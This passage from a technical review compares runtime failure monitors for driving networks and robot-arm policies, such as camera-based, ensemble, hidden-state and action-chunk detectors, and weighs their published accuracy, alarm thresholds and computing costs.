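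Stocco and colleagues tried three such numbers: the average brightness of the map, the average change since the previous map, and an autoencoder's loss on the map. Grewal and colleagues used the average change. In the printed formula, increases in one place cancel decreases in another, so attention that merely moved from the lane to a tree would score zero. The Gamma curve requires positive scores, so the program may well take absolute values at some point.

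Monte Carlo dropout passes the same image through the network many times and measures how much the steering angles differ. The angles differ because dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from relying on any one unit, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards. Grewal and colleagues had to add dropout layers to DAVE-2 and retrain it. The best setting switched off 5% of the units and used 32 passes.

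A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design and the same training images. Each starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. All of them receive the current camera image, and the monitor measures their disagreement. For both methods, let $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ be the $N$ steering angles for one image. Their mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \mu)^2$$

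In an invented example, five networks on a sunny straight output angles of 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0° and 2.0°, with a mean of 2° and a variance of 0.004. In a foggy bend, the same networks might output 8°, 3°, −2°, 10° and 1°. The mean is 4°, which looks reasonable, but the squared differences from it are 16, 1, 36, 36 and 9, so the variance is 98/5, or 19.6. A single network would have output only one of those five angles, with no sign that anything was wrong.

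### Which monitor won, and at what cost

| $F_3$, averaged over the three windows | 50 networks | 5 networks | Dropout, 32 passes | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 100% | 87% | 71% | 92% | 66% |
| Milder weather | 90% | 89% | 67% | 76% | 47% |
| Faults in the network | 93% | 93% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| All | 94% | 90% | 76% | 75% | 66% |

Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks were enough to gain most of their advantage. Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles beat SelfOracle and ThirdEye under all conditions. This is true with 50 networks, but in extreme weather the five-network ensemble scored lower than SelfOracle because only 42% of its alarms were correct, although it caught every failure. All the methods did worse when they had to warn earlier, and the 50-network ensemble fell from 100% at one second to 84% at three.

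Grewal and colleagues ran all the monitors on an ordinary desktop processor. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle and 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles, or about 260 milliseconds per image if the comparison is with five networks. It would have fallen behind the simulator in the SelfOracle experiments, which supplied 10 to 13 images per second. Sharifi and colleagues write that white-box monitors are often more accurate than black-box ones but need too much computation for small on-board computers. ThirdEye's speed is consistent with that, but the ensemble of five networks was the fastest monitor in the test.

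The memory figures are odd. The 50-network ensemble used 1.37 gigabytes and the best dropout setting 0.64, while ThirdEye used 7.3 and SelfOracle 27.6. An autoencoder for small images doesn't need 27.6 gigabytes, so SelfOracle's figure probably reflects how the test program loaded its data. The ensemble's figure is low because each DAVE-2 network takes up only about 4.7 megabytes. The runtime resource figures also exclude training. Grewal and colleagues trained 138 networks to build their ensembles, which is practical only for a network this small.

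### Why a camera monitor misses a fault in the network

SelfOracle's score depends only on the image, so a sound network and a faulty one shown the same sunny bend get the same score. A fault can raise the score only by steering the car somewhere that looks unfamiliar, and by then the car is nearly off the road.

In an example from Stocco and colleagues, a faulty DAVE-2 drives straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score jumps above its threshold a few seconds before the car leaves the track, whereas SelfOracle's stays low until the car is off it. Grewal and colleagues found a similar pattern in recall. SelfOracle caught 82% of the failures from planted faults one second ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 41% three seconds ahead, while ThirdEye caught 99%, 97% and 91%.

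ThirdEye's recall may be flat, however, partly because the monitor is detecting a faulty network. Its threshold and the sunny laps used to count false alarms both came from a sound network. A faulty network might produce strange attention maps all the time, even on stretches that it drives well, and none of those alarms would count against the monitor. Stocco and colleagues themselves attribute the steady results to the considerable internal uncertainty that these networks always have. Detecting a faulty network is valuable to a developer before release, but it doesn't help a driver decide when to take the wheel. A developer who doesn't know that the network is faulty would also have no sound one from which to set the threshold.

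The ensembles caught 92% to 95% of the failures caused by planted faults, depending on ensemble size, while SelfOracle caught 57%. They received the same images as SelfOracle and appear to have used no information from inside the faulty network. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several sunny laps without leaving the track, and they describe no ensemble built from faulty ones. The monitors then scored images from existing recordings. Apparently, then, a group of sound networks scored the view from a car that another, faulty network was steering.

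The ensemble probably outperforms SelfOracle because its networks were trained to steer. An autoencoder has to reconstruct every pixel, including sky and trees, and few of those pixels change when the car drifts across its lane. A steering network has learned to respond to the edges of the road, so its outputs change as soon as the car is badly placed. If so, the ensemble's advantage doesn't depend on access to the network that drives the car.

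The ensemble may miss a fault in the training images if the carmaker trains it on the same images, because all of its members can learn the same mistake and agree about it. A real developer with mislabelled data would face this situation, and the experiment does not cover it.

### The result in bad weather is less secure

Both studies support monitoring the network's internals to detect faults in the network. The table also suggests monitoring the inputs to detect unusual weather, but that finding did not hold in both studies.

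In the test by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle caught 95% of failures in extreme weather and ThirdEye caught 94%. SelfOracle led because its precision was 72%, against 19% for ThirdEye. Some of that lead may come from the settings, because each monitor ran at the alarm level that suited it best. The expected false-alarm rate on ordinary driving was 1% for SelfOracle and 5% for ThirdEye.

Stocco and colleagues had found the opposite two years earlier. Using the same laps, they reported $F_3$ scores in extreme weather of 80% for ThirdEye and 33% for SelfOracle. Grewal and colleagues trace the change to the timing of the windows. The earlier study counted every 15 images as one second, although the recordings came from machines with different frame rates, while the later study used each recording's actual rate. The 33% is also inconsistent with SelfOracle's published precision and recall in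 that test, 23% and 87%, which give an $F_3$ of 68%. Averaging over different kinds of weather may explain some of that gap. The order of the two monitors also flipped in milder weather, where ThirdEye led by 80% to 69% in the earlier study and SelfOracle led by 76% to 47% in the later one.

In both studies, ThirdEye scored well above the camera monitor on planted faults, 96% to 69% in the first and 84% to 57% in the second. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a camera monitor is weak against faults in the network than that it is the better choice in a snowstorm.

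### What the labels hide

SelfOracle's makers call it black-box. Grewal and colleagues point out in a footnote that "data-box" would be more accurate, because SelfOracle learns from the images used to train the car. They keep the usual term for simplicity. They call their own ensembles white-box, as Sharifi and colleagues do.

| Monitor | Reads during the drive | Needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | Camera images | Images of ordinary driving |
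| ThirdEye | Gradients of the steering angle | Images of ordinary driving and a sound network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Steering angles from repeated passes | A network with dropout layers, usually retrained |
| Deep ensemble | Steering angles from several networks | The training images, the network's design and several rounds of training |

*ThirdEye* is inconsistent about whether its tool needs the car's training data. The method section assumes access to the images that trained the car, while the discussion lists needing no training data as an advantage. Any set of ordinary drives would probably do, since ThirdEye uses them only to learn what normal attention maps look like. Ordinary drives would probably work for SelfOracle too, but with a drawback. A carmaker that buys a finished network could train the autoencoder on its own recordings of sunny drives, but the monitor would then judge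 familiarity by those recordings, which may differ from what the supplier's network had learned.

If the supplier withheld the weights, that carmaker could not run ThirdEye, because computing gradients requires them. It couldn't build a faithful ensemble either. It could still train a few steering networks on its own recordings and watch for disagreement among them. If the above reading of the planted-fault test is right, Grewal and colleagues did something close to this, and their best "white-box" monitor could be used without any access to the car's network.

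The labels are even harder to apply to driving software made of separate modules. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, monitor Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, by reading the messages that pass between its modules: detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned route and the control commands. They call these internal signals, but each is an ordinary output of one module, and the monitor needs no weights or gradients. It predicts collisions up to three seconds ahead. With false alarms held to about 5% of safe moments, its recall was higher than the best competing monitor's by 15.2 percentage points on motorways and 23.8 points in towns. Each prediction took 6.26 milliseconds on a processor.

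### What newer driving networks have changed

DAVE-2 outputs one steering angle per image, which gives a black-box monitor little information. Networks of the 2020s plan a path several seconds long, from which a monitor can predict far more about what the car is about to do. Black-box monitors are therefore considerably stronger than they were in the DAVE-2 experiments.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared white-box and black-box monitors of VAD, a network that plans three seconds of driving from camera images. They trained the white-box monitor on VAD's hidden state and the black-box monitor on what was visible from outside: the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. Both predicted when the plan would stray more than 2 metres, on average, from a human driver's path. The white-box monitor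 reached a ROC-AUC of 86.8%, and the black-box monitor 92.4%. A monitor with both sets of inputs reached 91.7%, so adding the hidden state brought no measurable improvement over the black-box monitor.

The comparison is partly circular because the error is defined using the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it for a failure that the black-box monitor could not detect directly. The task was to predict whether the planned path would touch the edge of the road, and the monitor had no map. The black-box monitor still scored 81.8%, compared with 78.0% for the hidden-state monitor and 80.2% for the two combined. In predicting whether the path would come within a metre of another road user, the black-box and hidden-state monitors both scored about 70%.

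Advani and colleagues' results also show how easily a weak baseline can make a white-box monitor look good. On a broader definition of failure, the hidden state scored 84.4%, compared with 81.5% for the planned path and command alone and 75.3% for the car's motion and command alone. But the planned path, motion and command together scored 90.0%, higher than the hidden state.

Those experiments used recordings of human driving, so VAD's plans never moved a car. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) let VAD and two other networks drive in a simulator and trained a small monitor on their hidden states to predict collisions, red-light violations and similar failures within two seconds. On all three networks, this white-box monitor had a higher ROC-AUC than the strongest black-box monitor, which measures how much the plan changes from one moment to the next. The white-box monitor reached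 85.3% against 81.0% on VAD, and 83.3% against 71.5% on a network called DriveTransformer. Reading the hidden states added under 3% to the computing time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Advani and colleagues trained both their monitors on examples of failure, using the same kind of classifier. In the main comparison of *SRP*, the white-box monitor learns from recorded failures, while the monitor it is compared with only summarizes changes in the plan and controls, so training may explain part of the difference. The authors say their experiments give no universal ranking of internal and external information.

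The choice of alarm level also matters, because a score that separates good moments from bad ones better on average can still give worse alarms. When Liang, Lou and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance on other routes, as a carmaker would have to, the black-box monitor caught 60.1% of DriveTransformer's failures. The white-box monitor caught 43.7%, despite raising slightly more false alarms. On the other two networks, the white-box monitor still did better.

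The older monitors have had mixed results on newer systems. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used SelfOracle as a baseline for a driving VLA, where it flagged 3 of 9 unsafe cases and raised 16 false alarms in 91 safe ones. Nine cases are very few, but Advani and colleagues found something similar with 5,119 images. How unusual VAD's image features were did not predict whether its plan would fail, with a ROC-AUC of exactly 50%, no better than chance. Unfamiliarity predicted failure in a simulator where researchers caused failures by changing the weather, but it is a poor predictor for a network whose errors arise in ordinary traffic.

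Monte Carlo dropout has done better. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the most certain group to 14.96% in the least certain. The relationship is strong, but an alarm on every drive in the least certain group would still be false 85% of the time.

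Uncertainty also fails to warn of danger when the planner is confident and wrong, as it did for the drone. In one simulated drive in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a pedestrian stands in the lane. A monitor that tracks the planner's scores for its candidate paths intervenes only after three uncertain readings in a row. It doesn't get them, and the car hits the pedestrian. With a separate check of the planned path against the road ahead, the car stops in time.

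## Robot arms monitored through the policy's hidden states

Hidden states helped predict the failures of driving networks in one comparison but did not improve the predictions in another. Many white-box monitors for robot arms build on the detector in *SAFE*, by Gu, Ju and colleagues. At each decision, a small trained network turns one of the policy's hidden states into a failure score. The detector did fairly well on simulated tasks not seen in training, but much less well on a real arm. Several teams have since changed what such a detector learns from and which part of the policy it reads.

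### From hidden state to action

Gu and colleagues tested three VLAs. OpenVLA produces one action at a time as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces words, and these tokens encode the gripper's movement, rotation and grip. π0 starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into an action chunk. At each pass, the network computes a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. π0-FAST also produces tokens, but they encode a compressed chunk. In the tests of *FailureSpot* (2026), a later failure detector, π0 plans 50 actions at a time and π0-FAST plans 10, and the robot executes the first five before planning again.

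SAFE takes the hidden state from the last layer, just before the network converts it into token probabilities or a velocity. Each decision produces many such vectors, one per token in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, and one per planned action in each refinement pass in π0. The detector needs a single vector $e_t$, so Gu and colleagues tried the first vector, the last, the average, and the first and last joined together. For the simulated tests, they kept whichever worked best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks.

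### One failure zone for many tasks

Classifiers trained on a language model's hidden states can detect false answers, so Gu and colleagues tried the same approach on VLAs. They expected the hidden states to carry information about success and failure in a form common to many tasks, so that one detector could cover even tasks with no recorded failures.

To check this, they plotted the hidden states of π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in simulation. They used t-SNE, which plots long vectors in two dimensions and keeps similar ones close together, without giving it any information about outcomes. Hidden states from failed rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, which they call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the hidden states stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

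The zone may reflect how π0-FAST fails on these tasks more than any general representation of failure. Its actions usually became unstable, and the arm moved into odd positions outside the camera's view. Failures this similar should produce similar hidden states whatever the task. OpenVLA mostly froze or shook, and its failures formed many small clusters. On the real arm, successes and failures overlapped in the plot, and Gu and colleagues suggest that the failures were too varied to form one group.

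### Two ways to compute the score

The simpler version of SAFE uses a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), here a two-layer network $g$ that looks at each hidden state separately. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training pushes this total towards $t$, its highest possible value, in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones:

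$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_{\text{failures}}\;\sum_t (t - s_t) \;+\; \sum_{\text{successes}}\;\sum_t s_t$$

The loss is linear in each step's output, so the network minimizes it by outputting values near 0 or 1. The score is therefore roughly the number of steps so far that looked more like failure than success.

The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at every step, so it can interpret the current hidden state in the light of earlier ones. Its score $s_t = \sigma(\text{LSTM}(e_{0:t}))$ always lies between 0 and 1, and each step adds the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction:

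$$\ell_t = -\log s_t \;\text{ if the rollout failed}, \qquad \ell_t = -\log(1-s_t) \;\text{ if it succeeded}$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the step comes from a failed rollout and 2.30 if it comes from a successful one. Both versions give every step of a failed rollout the same label, including the steps before anything went wrong.

### A threshold that changes with time

The MLP's running total rises even in a good rollout, so any fixed threshold would be too high early on or too low later. SAFE uses a time-varying conformal band instead. From held-out successful rollouts, it computes the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a width $w_t$, which is larger where the scores vary more. Each successful rollout $j$ then contributes one number, its largest excess over the average, measured in widths:

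$$r_j = \max_t \frac{s_t^{(j)} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

The alarm threshold is $\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$, where $q$ is chosen from the sorted values of $r_j$ in the same way as an ordinary conformal threshold. Each rollout contributes one value, so the limit on false alarms applies to whole rollouts, not single steps.

In an invented example, successful rollouts add an average of 0.1 to the score per step, and the threshold at step $t$ is $0.2t$. A new rollout also adds 0.1 per step for 20 steps, so its score is 2.0 when the threshold is 4.0. Then the robot drops a pot, and each further step adds 0.9. At step 22 the score is 3.8 and the threshold is 4.4. At step 23 the score reaches 4.7, which exceeds the threshold of 4.6 and triggers the alarm. A fixed threshold with the same margin at the end of a 50-step rollout would be 10, and it would not trigger the alarm until step 29.

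Gu and colleagues set the band using training tasks and then applied it to new tasks, where rollouts may differ from those in training. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen limit in two of their five test settings and exceeded it in the other three.

### Fairly good in simulation, weaker on a real arm

In simulation, Gu and colleagues recorded 50 rollouts of each LIBERO-10 task with each of the three policies and kept three tasks out of training. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on two simulated robots in the SimplerEnv benchmark, with four tasks per robot and one of the four kept out. On a real Franka arm, they ran π0-FAST on 13 tasks, kept three out of training, and collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task.

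The LIBERO simulator stops when the robot succeeds, but a failed rollout runs until time is up. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. To avoid this, Gu and colleagues cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the ROC-AUC.

The SAFE paper compares SAFE with simpler scores that use the same hidden states but no trained network. Each score is the distance from $e_t$ to stored hidden states of successful rollouts minus its distance to those of failed rollouts. In simulation, the best of these scores used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors.

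| ROC-AUC on unseen tasks | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 73.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 80.4% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 73.3% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Average in simulation | 78.0% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 64.2% | 58.7% | 59.5% |

SAFE leads by three to four points on average in simulation, but most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each robot had only one unseen task. The averages over the three LIBERO rows are 75.7% for the MLP, 76.0% for the LSTM and 74.8% for cosine distance. Much of the separation between success and failure is therefore already in the hidden states, and anyone with labelled examples of both can use it without training a network.

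On the real arm, the MLP's ROC-AUC was 86.8% on tasks from training and 64.2% on new ones. The best distance score on this arm reached 60.3% on new tasks. The 3.9-point difference between the two methods on new tasks was smaller than the variation between different choices of unseen tasks.

SAFE uses a hidden state that the policy has already computed, so it adds under 1 millisecond per decision, less than 1% of the time that π0 or π0-FAST takes to plan. Training takes less than a minute. Most of the effort goes into collecting failures, 390 of them on the real arm.

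People also watched the failed rollouts and marked when each one needed intervention. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, the MLP flagged about 40% of the failures after the very first step. Hardly anything can have gone wrong by then, so those alarms probably reflect a scene or task that the policy handles badly rather than a mistake such as dropping a pot. They are still useful warnings.

Gu and colleagues say they do not know how well the detector transfers between robot bodies or from simulation to reality. In SimplerEnv, they trained a separate detector for each robot because the two policies had different hidden states. They used hidden states from only the last layer.

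### How much of the signal is available elsewhere

Gu and colleagues found that token probabilities predicted failure poorly, with average ROC-AUCs between 54% and 62% on unseen tasks. However, they applied fixed formulas to the probabilities, such as the average uncertainty over the tokens, while SAFE learned from failures. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on the probabilities and compared it with several detectors trained on SAFE's hidden states. The table gives the best detector of each kind, with each result averaged over 21 choices of unseen tasks.

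| ROC-AUC on unseen tasks | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 83.4% | 85.9% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 73.0% | 83.2% |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 57.4% | 68.4% |

The two signals work about equally well in simulation, but hidden states lead by 10 to 11 points on the real arms. The comparison slightly favours hidden states, because their column shows the best of five detectors and the other column shows the best of two. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues call the monitor of token probabilities black-box. But a robot's controller normally receives only the chosen action, so an engineer would need the policy's developer to expose the probabilities. π0 does not produce token probabilities.

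Camera images also contain much of the information that predicts failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear readout on π0.5, a successor to π0, to estimate how much of a task remained. They trained the same readout on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built, which had never learned to predict robot actions. As failure detectors in simulation, the π0.5 readout reached a ROC-AUC of 93% and the PaliGemma readout 88%. The PaliGemma monitor is black-box because it uses only the policy's images and instructions. It appears to lose about five points, and it needs a second network of 3 billion parameters running beside the policy, whereas the π0.5 readout uses a hidden state that the policy already computes.

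### When does a failed rollout start to fail?

A robot may carry a carrot to a bowl perfectly and drop it at the last moment. SAFE labels the whole carry as failure, and its MLP makes the problem worse. Writing $p_\tau$ for the output at step $\tau$, the loss for a failed rollout of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-s_t)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}(T-\tau+1)(1-p_\tau)$$

The first of 50 steps therefore counts 50 times as much as the last, although it is the least likely to show a mistake.

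Francis-Meretzki and colleagues changed the training target. Their detector outputs a probability of success $f_t$, and training pulls it towards the prediction at the next step. Only the final step learns directly from the outcome $y$, which here is 1 for success:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(f_t-\bar f_{t+1})^2 + (f_T-y)^2$$

The bar marks a slightly older copy of the network, used to keep training stable. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method for estimating future reward. Suppose eight in ten rollouts succeed once the robot has a firm grip on the carrot. In the two that fail, SAFE's loss pulls the score at that moment towards certain failure, while the temporal-difference loss pulls it towards the next prediction, which already reflects the eight successes.

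The change mainly improved the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, which Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. For SAFE's LSTM on unseen tasks, the score fell from 0.172 to 0.097 with π0 and from 0.288 to 0.215 on the Franka arm. ROC-AUC rose from 65.0% to 82.9% with π0 and from 56.7% to 68.4% on the Franka arm, but fell by about four points with OpenVLA and UniVLA in LIBERO.

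*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to find the moment of failure without anyone marking when the failure began. The detector takes hidden states from the part of the policy that produces actions, averaged over several layers for OpenVLA. One part of the loss requires the detector's highest score in a failed rollout to exceed its highest score in a successful one by a margin. The other part finds the sharpest rise in the score and requires the average score after the rise to exceed the average before it.

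On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, this detector reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4% with OpenVLA and 89.2% with π0, compared with 77.5% and 80.1% for SAFE's MLP. On a real xArm 6, it scored 91.4% on new cube tasks and 97.2% on new kitchen tasks, while SAFE's MLP scored 79.7% and 87.8%. Park and colleagues also trained their network with the same label on every step, keeping all other settings the same. Balanced accuracy dropped by about 19 points with both OpenVLA and π0, which is good evidence that the labels matter.

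VLA-TuG, the detector in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, takes nearly the opposite approach. It trains on each failed rollout only up to the moment of failure. The rationale is that later steps would teach it to recognise attempts that have already failed, when the aim is to recognise those about to fail. Google's Gemini model identified the moments of failure from video, at a cost of about one cent per failed rollout. VLA-TuG takes the hidden states from a layer in the vision-language part of the policy and averages them separately over the tokens of each camera and of the instruction.

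The main measure counts an alarm as correct only if it comes no later than the failure, and covers false-alarm rates up to 40%. An alarm raised at random at the start would score 20%. On tasks that needed a skill absent from training, such as pushing a button, VLA-TuG scored 39.0% and SAFE's LSTM 30.1%. On new combinations of familiar skills and objects, VLA-TuG scored 47.0% and SAFE's MLP 46.2%. On a real arm with an unseen task, VLA-TuG scored 25.8% and SAFE's LSTM 25.1%, so both gave little warning before the failure.

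The same test shows the limits of simple distances. One distance method scored 71.2% on familiar skills, more than VLA-TuG's 67.8%, but only 15.9% on a missing skill. Distances work well when new failures resemble stored ones, which may be why they came so close to SAFE on LIBERO.

Park and colleagues treat the steps before a failure as normal behaviour, while VLA-TuG treats them as the best evidence that a failure is coming. Each approach suits the measure used in its own study, since balanced accuracy also rewards alarms raised after the failure. Neither study tested the other's detector.

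VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is likely, such as a missed grasp or a stalled arm, so that the robot can choose a suitable response. On unseen simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher than a baseline that always predicts the most common kind. If all ten kinds occur in the test, the largest improvement would be from 10% to about 18%. On the real arm, the improvement on an unseen task was only 8%.

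### A monitor trained only on successes

The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues avoids the problem of labelling failures because it never sees one in training. It reads one layer in the vision-language part of π0.5, averaged over all tokens, and estimates the share of the task that remains. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, that share is $1 - t/T$, so the labels cost nothing. The failure score is the estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ minus the share that should remain if the robot were on schedule:

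$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

Here $\mu_T$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 200 steps and the probe estimates at step 100 that 80% of the task remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

On unseen tasks in simulation, the probe's ROC-AUC was 90.0% and that of SAFE's MLP was 89.6%. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.12 for the MLP. Part of the probe's accuracy may come from elapsed time. If the robot gets stuck with 30% of the task left, the score rises from 0.3 at step 200 to 0.8 at step 300, although the scene hasn't changed. This would raise the ROC-AUC on any test in which failures last longer than successes. Gu and colleagues removed this effect by cutting their rollouts. Elapsed time also gives little early warning. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of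 the way through the rollout and 19% by halfway.

On a real Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues scored single moments instead of whole rollouts. The probe's lead was larger here, with 81% on unseen tasks against 60% for SAFE's MLP. But the test had only 20 rollouts per task, and the results were unstable. For pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 26% when its training included the task and 84% when it did not.

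### False alarms when conditions change

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE in scenes with added clutter, new objects and reworded instructions. They then retrained it and reset its threshold using rollouts that included such changes. On a real arm running π0-FAST, this raised the F1 score, averaged over nine alarm levels, from 75% to 81%. With π0, the score rose from 41% to 54%, but failures were so common that raising an alarm on every rollout would have scored 73%.

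Their work also gives early evidence that detectors can transfer from simulation to real robots. A detector trained only on simulated rollouts, with its threshold set on real ones, did better than one trained on the smaller set of real rollouts. Engineers may therefore need real failures mainly to set and test the threshold, which takes fewer of them than training does.

A classifier with a high ROC-AUC can still raise too many alarms to be usable. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a linear classifier on activations from a middle layer of OpenVLA. With part of the camera image blacked out, it separated the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with a ROC-AUC of 97.2%, compared with 49.6% for a method that measured disagreement between OpenVLA's actions on slightly altered images. However, the training and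 test data shared the same tasks and starting positions, and the classifier's ROC-AUC fell to 68.9% when the image was shifted instead of partly covered. The classifier also raised 3.3 separate alarms per rollout under normal conditions. Its threshold was set so that 5% of normal steps would exceed it, which adds up over a long rollout. SAFE's band instead limits the share of whole rollouts with any alarm.

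VLA-TuG sets its threshold to meet two limits together: a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a minimum share $\beta$ of failures caught in time. If the calibration data cannot support both, the procedure returns no threshold, as happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the limits. Where it did return one, the false-alarm limit held on unseen tasks in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the usual conformal methods. With both limits and the share $\pi$ of rollouts that fail, an engineer can also compute a lower limit on precision:

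$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 20% and $\beta$ at 60%, the guaranteed precision is 67% if the robot fails 40% of the time, but only 6% if it fails 2% of the time.

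## Robot arms monitored through their planned actions alone

A company that buys a robot policy without its weights cannot use a detector like SAFE, which needs the policy's hidden states. ActProbe, built by Huang and colleagues, needs only a written description of the task and the action chunks that the policy sends to the robot. In its developers' tests, ActProbe predicted failures on unfamiliar tasks better than SAFE did, but other teams have since found a much smaller lead or none. ActProbe also performed poorly on a real robot.

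### Two numbers per decision

A policy usually plans further ahead than the robot moves before the next decision. If the policy plans $H$ actions and the robot executes the first $s$, the other $H-s$ cover the same moments as the start of the next chunk. ActProbe compares the two plans for those moments. Write $a_{t+i|t}$ for the action that the policy plans at time $t$ for time $t+i$, a list of $D$ numbers. The temporal consistency error (TCE) is the mean squared difference between the old plan and the new one:

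$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t-s} - a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2$$

The action chunk magnitude (ACM) is the length of the whole new chunk, treated as one long vector:

$$\text{ACM}_t = \sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2}$$

In an invented example, an arm slides over a table, and each action has two numbers, the centimetres to move right and the centimetres to move forward. The policy plans a chunk of four actions, and the arm executes the first two before the policy plans again. The previous chunk was four steps of 1 cm to the right, so two of those steps remain.

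| New chunk | TCE | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps of 1 cm to the right | 0 | 2 |
| Four steps of 1 cm to the left | 2 | 2 |
| Four steps of 3 cm to the right | 2 | 6 |
| Four steps of no movement | 0.5 | 0 |

When the arm turns left, the plans differ by 2 cm in each of the two shared steps. The squared differences add up to 8, and dividing by 2 × 2 gives a TCE of 2. A sudden acceleration to the right gives the same TCE, but its ACM is three times as large. If the arm stays still for another decision, TCE drops to 0, and only the low ACM shows that it has stopped.

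Both signals depend on how the policy is set up. OpenVLA plans one action at a time, so its chunks never overlap. Huang and colleagues instead use the squared change from the previous action, which makes an intended change of direction look like inconsistency. ACM measures speed if the actions are movements, as in the example, but depends on the arm's position if they are target positions. The policy's interface must also pass on the whole chunk, including actions the robot will never execute.

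The part of VLA-FAIL that monitors the policy's output uses almost the same error. Seligmann and colleagues divide the error by the speed of the movement, so that fast motion does not count as inconsistent just because its numbers are larger. They also smooth it heavily over time, because a policy sometimes changes its plan in successful runs too.

### Failing arms are not always erratic

Large values accompany only some failures. Huang and colleagues associate the two because normal progress consists of small, smooth movements and oversized corrections often precede a failure. In the recordings for *FailureSpot*, π0-FAST often swung its arm widely, but π0 tended to repeat the same unsuccessful grasp and OpenVLA tended to freeze. Repeated grasps can produce very consistent action chunks, and the actions of a frozen arm have a magnitude near zero.

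A monitor can do worse than chance if it scores larger values of inconsistency and magnitude as more likely failures. In one experiment, *FailureSpot* trained detectors without labelled failures, using hidden states as input and a target computed from the actions alone that rose with both signals. On unseen tasks, the detectors reached a ROC-AUC of about 74% with π0-FAST but only 30% to 35% with π0, well below chance, because π0's calmer rollouts were more often the failures. ActProbe avoids this problem by learning from labelled successes and failures which patterns of the two signals precede a failure.

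Some action patterns indicate failure more consistently across policies than others. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, compared several patterns on three smaller policies in simulation. Counting how often a joint reversed direction separated failures from successes on all three, with ROC-AUCs of 93%, 79% and 91%. Superialist checks a drone's heading for much the same sign. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, worked well for a policy that picks its movements from a fixed set (88%) but not for one that refines them gradually from noise (41%). Counting breaches of a speed limit scored between 41% and 69%, although Gupta calls speed checks the most common safety mechanism in deployment code. These figures cover whole rollouts, so they don't show how early a monitor could warn of a failure.

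### A small network that knows the task

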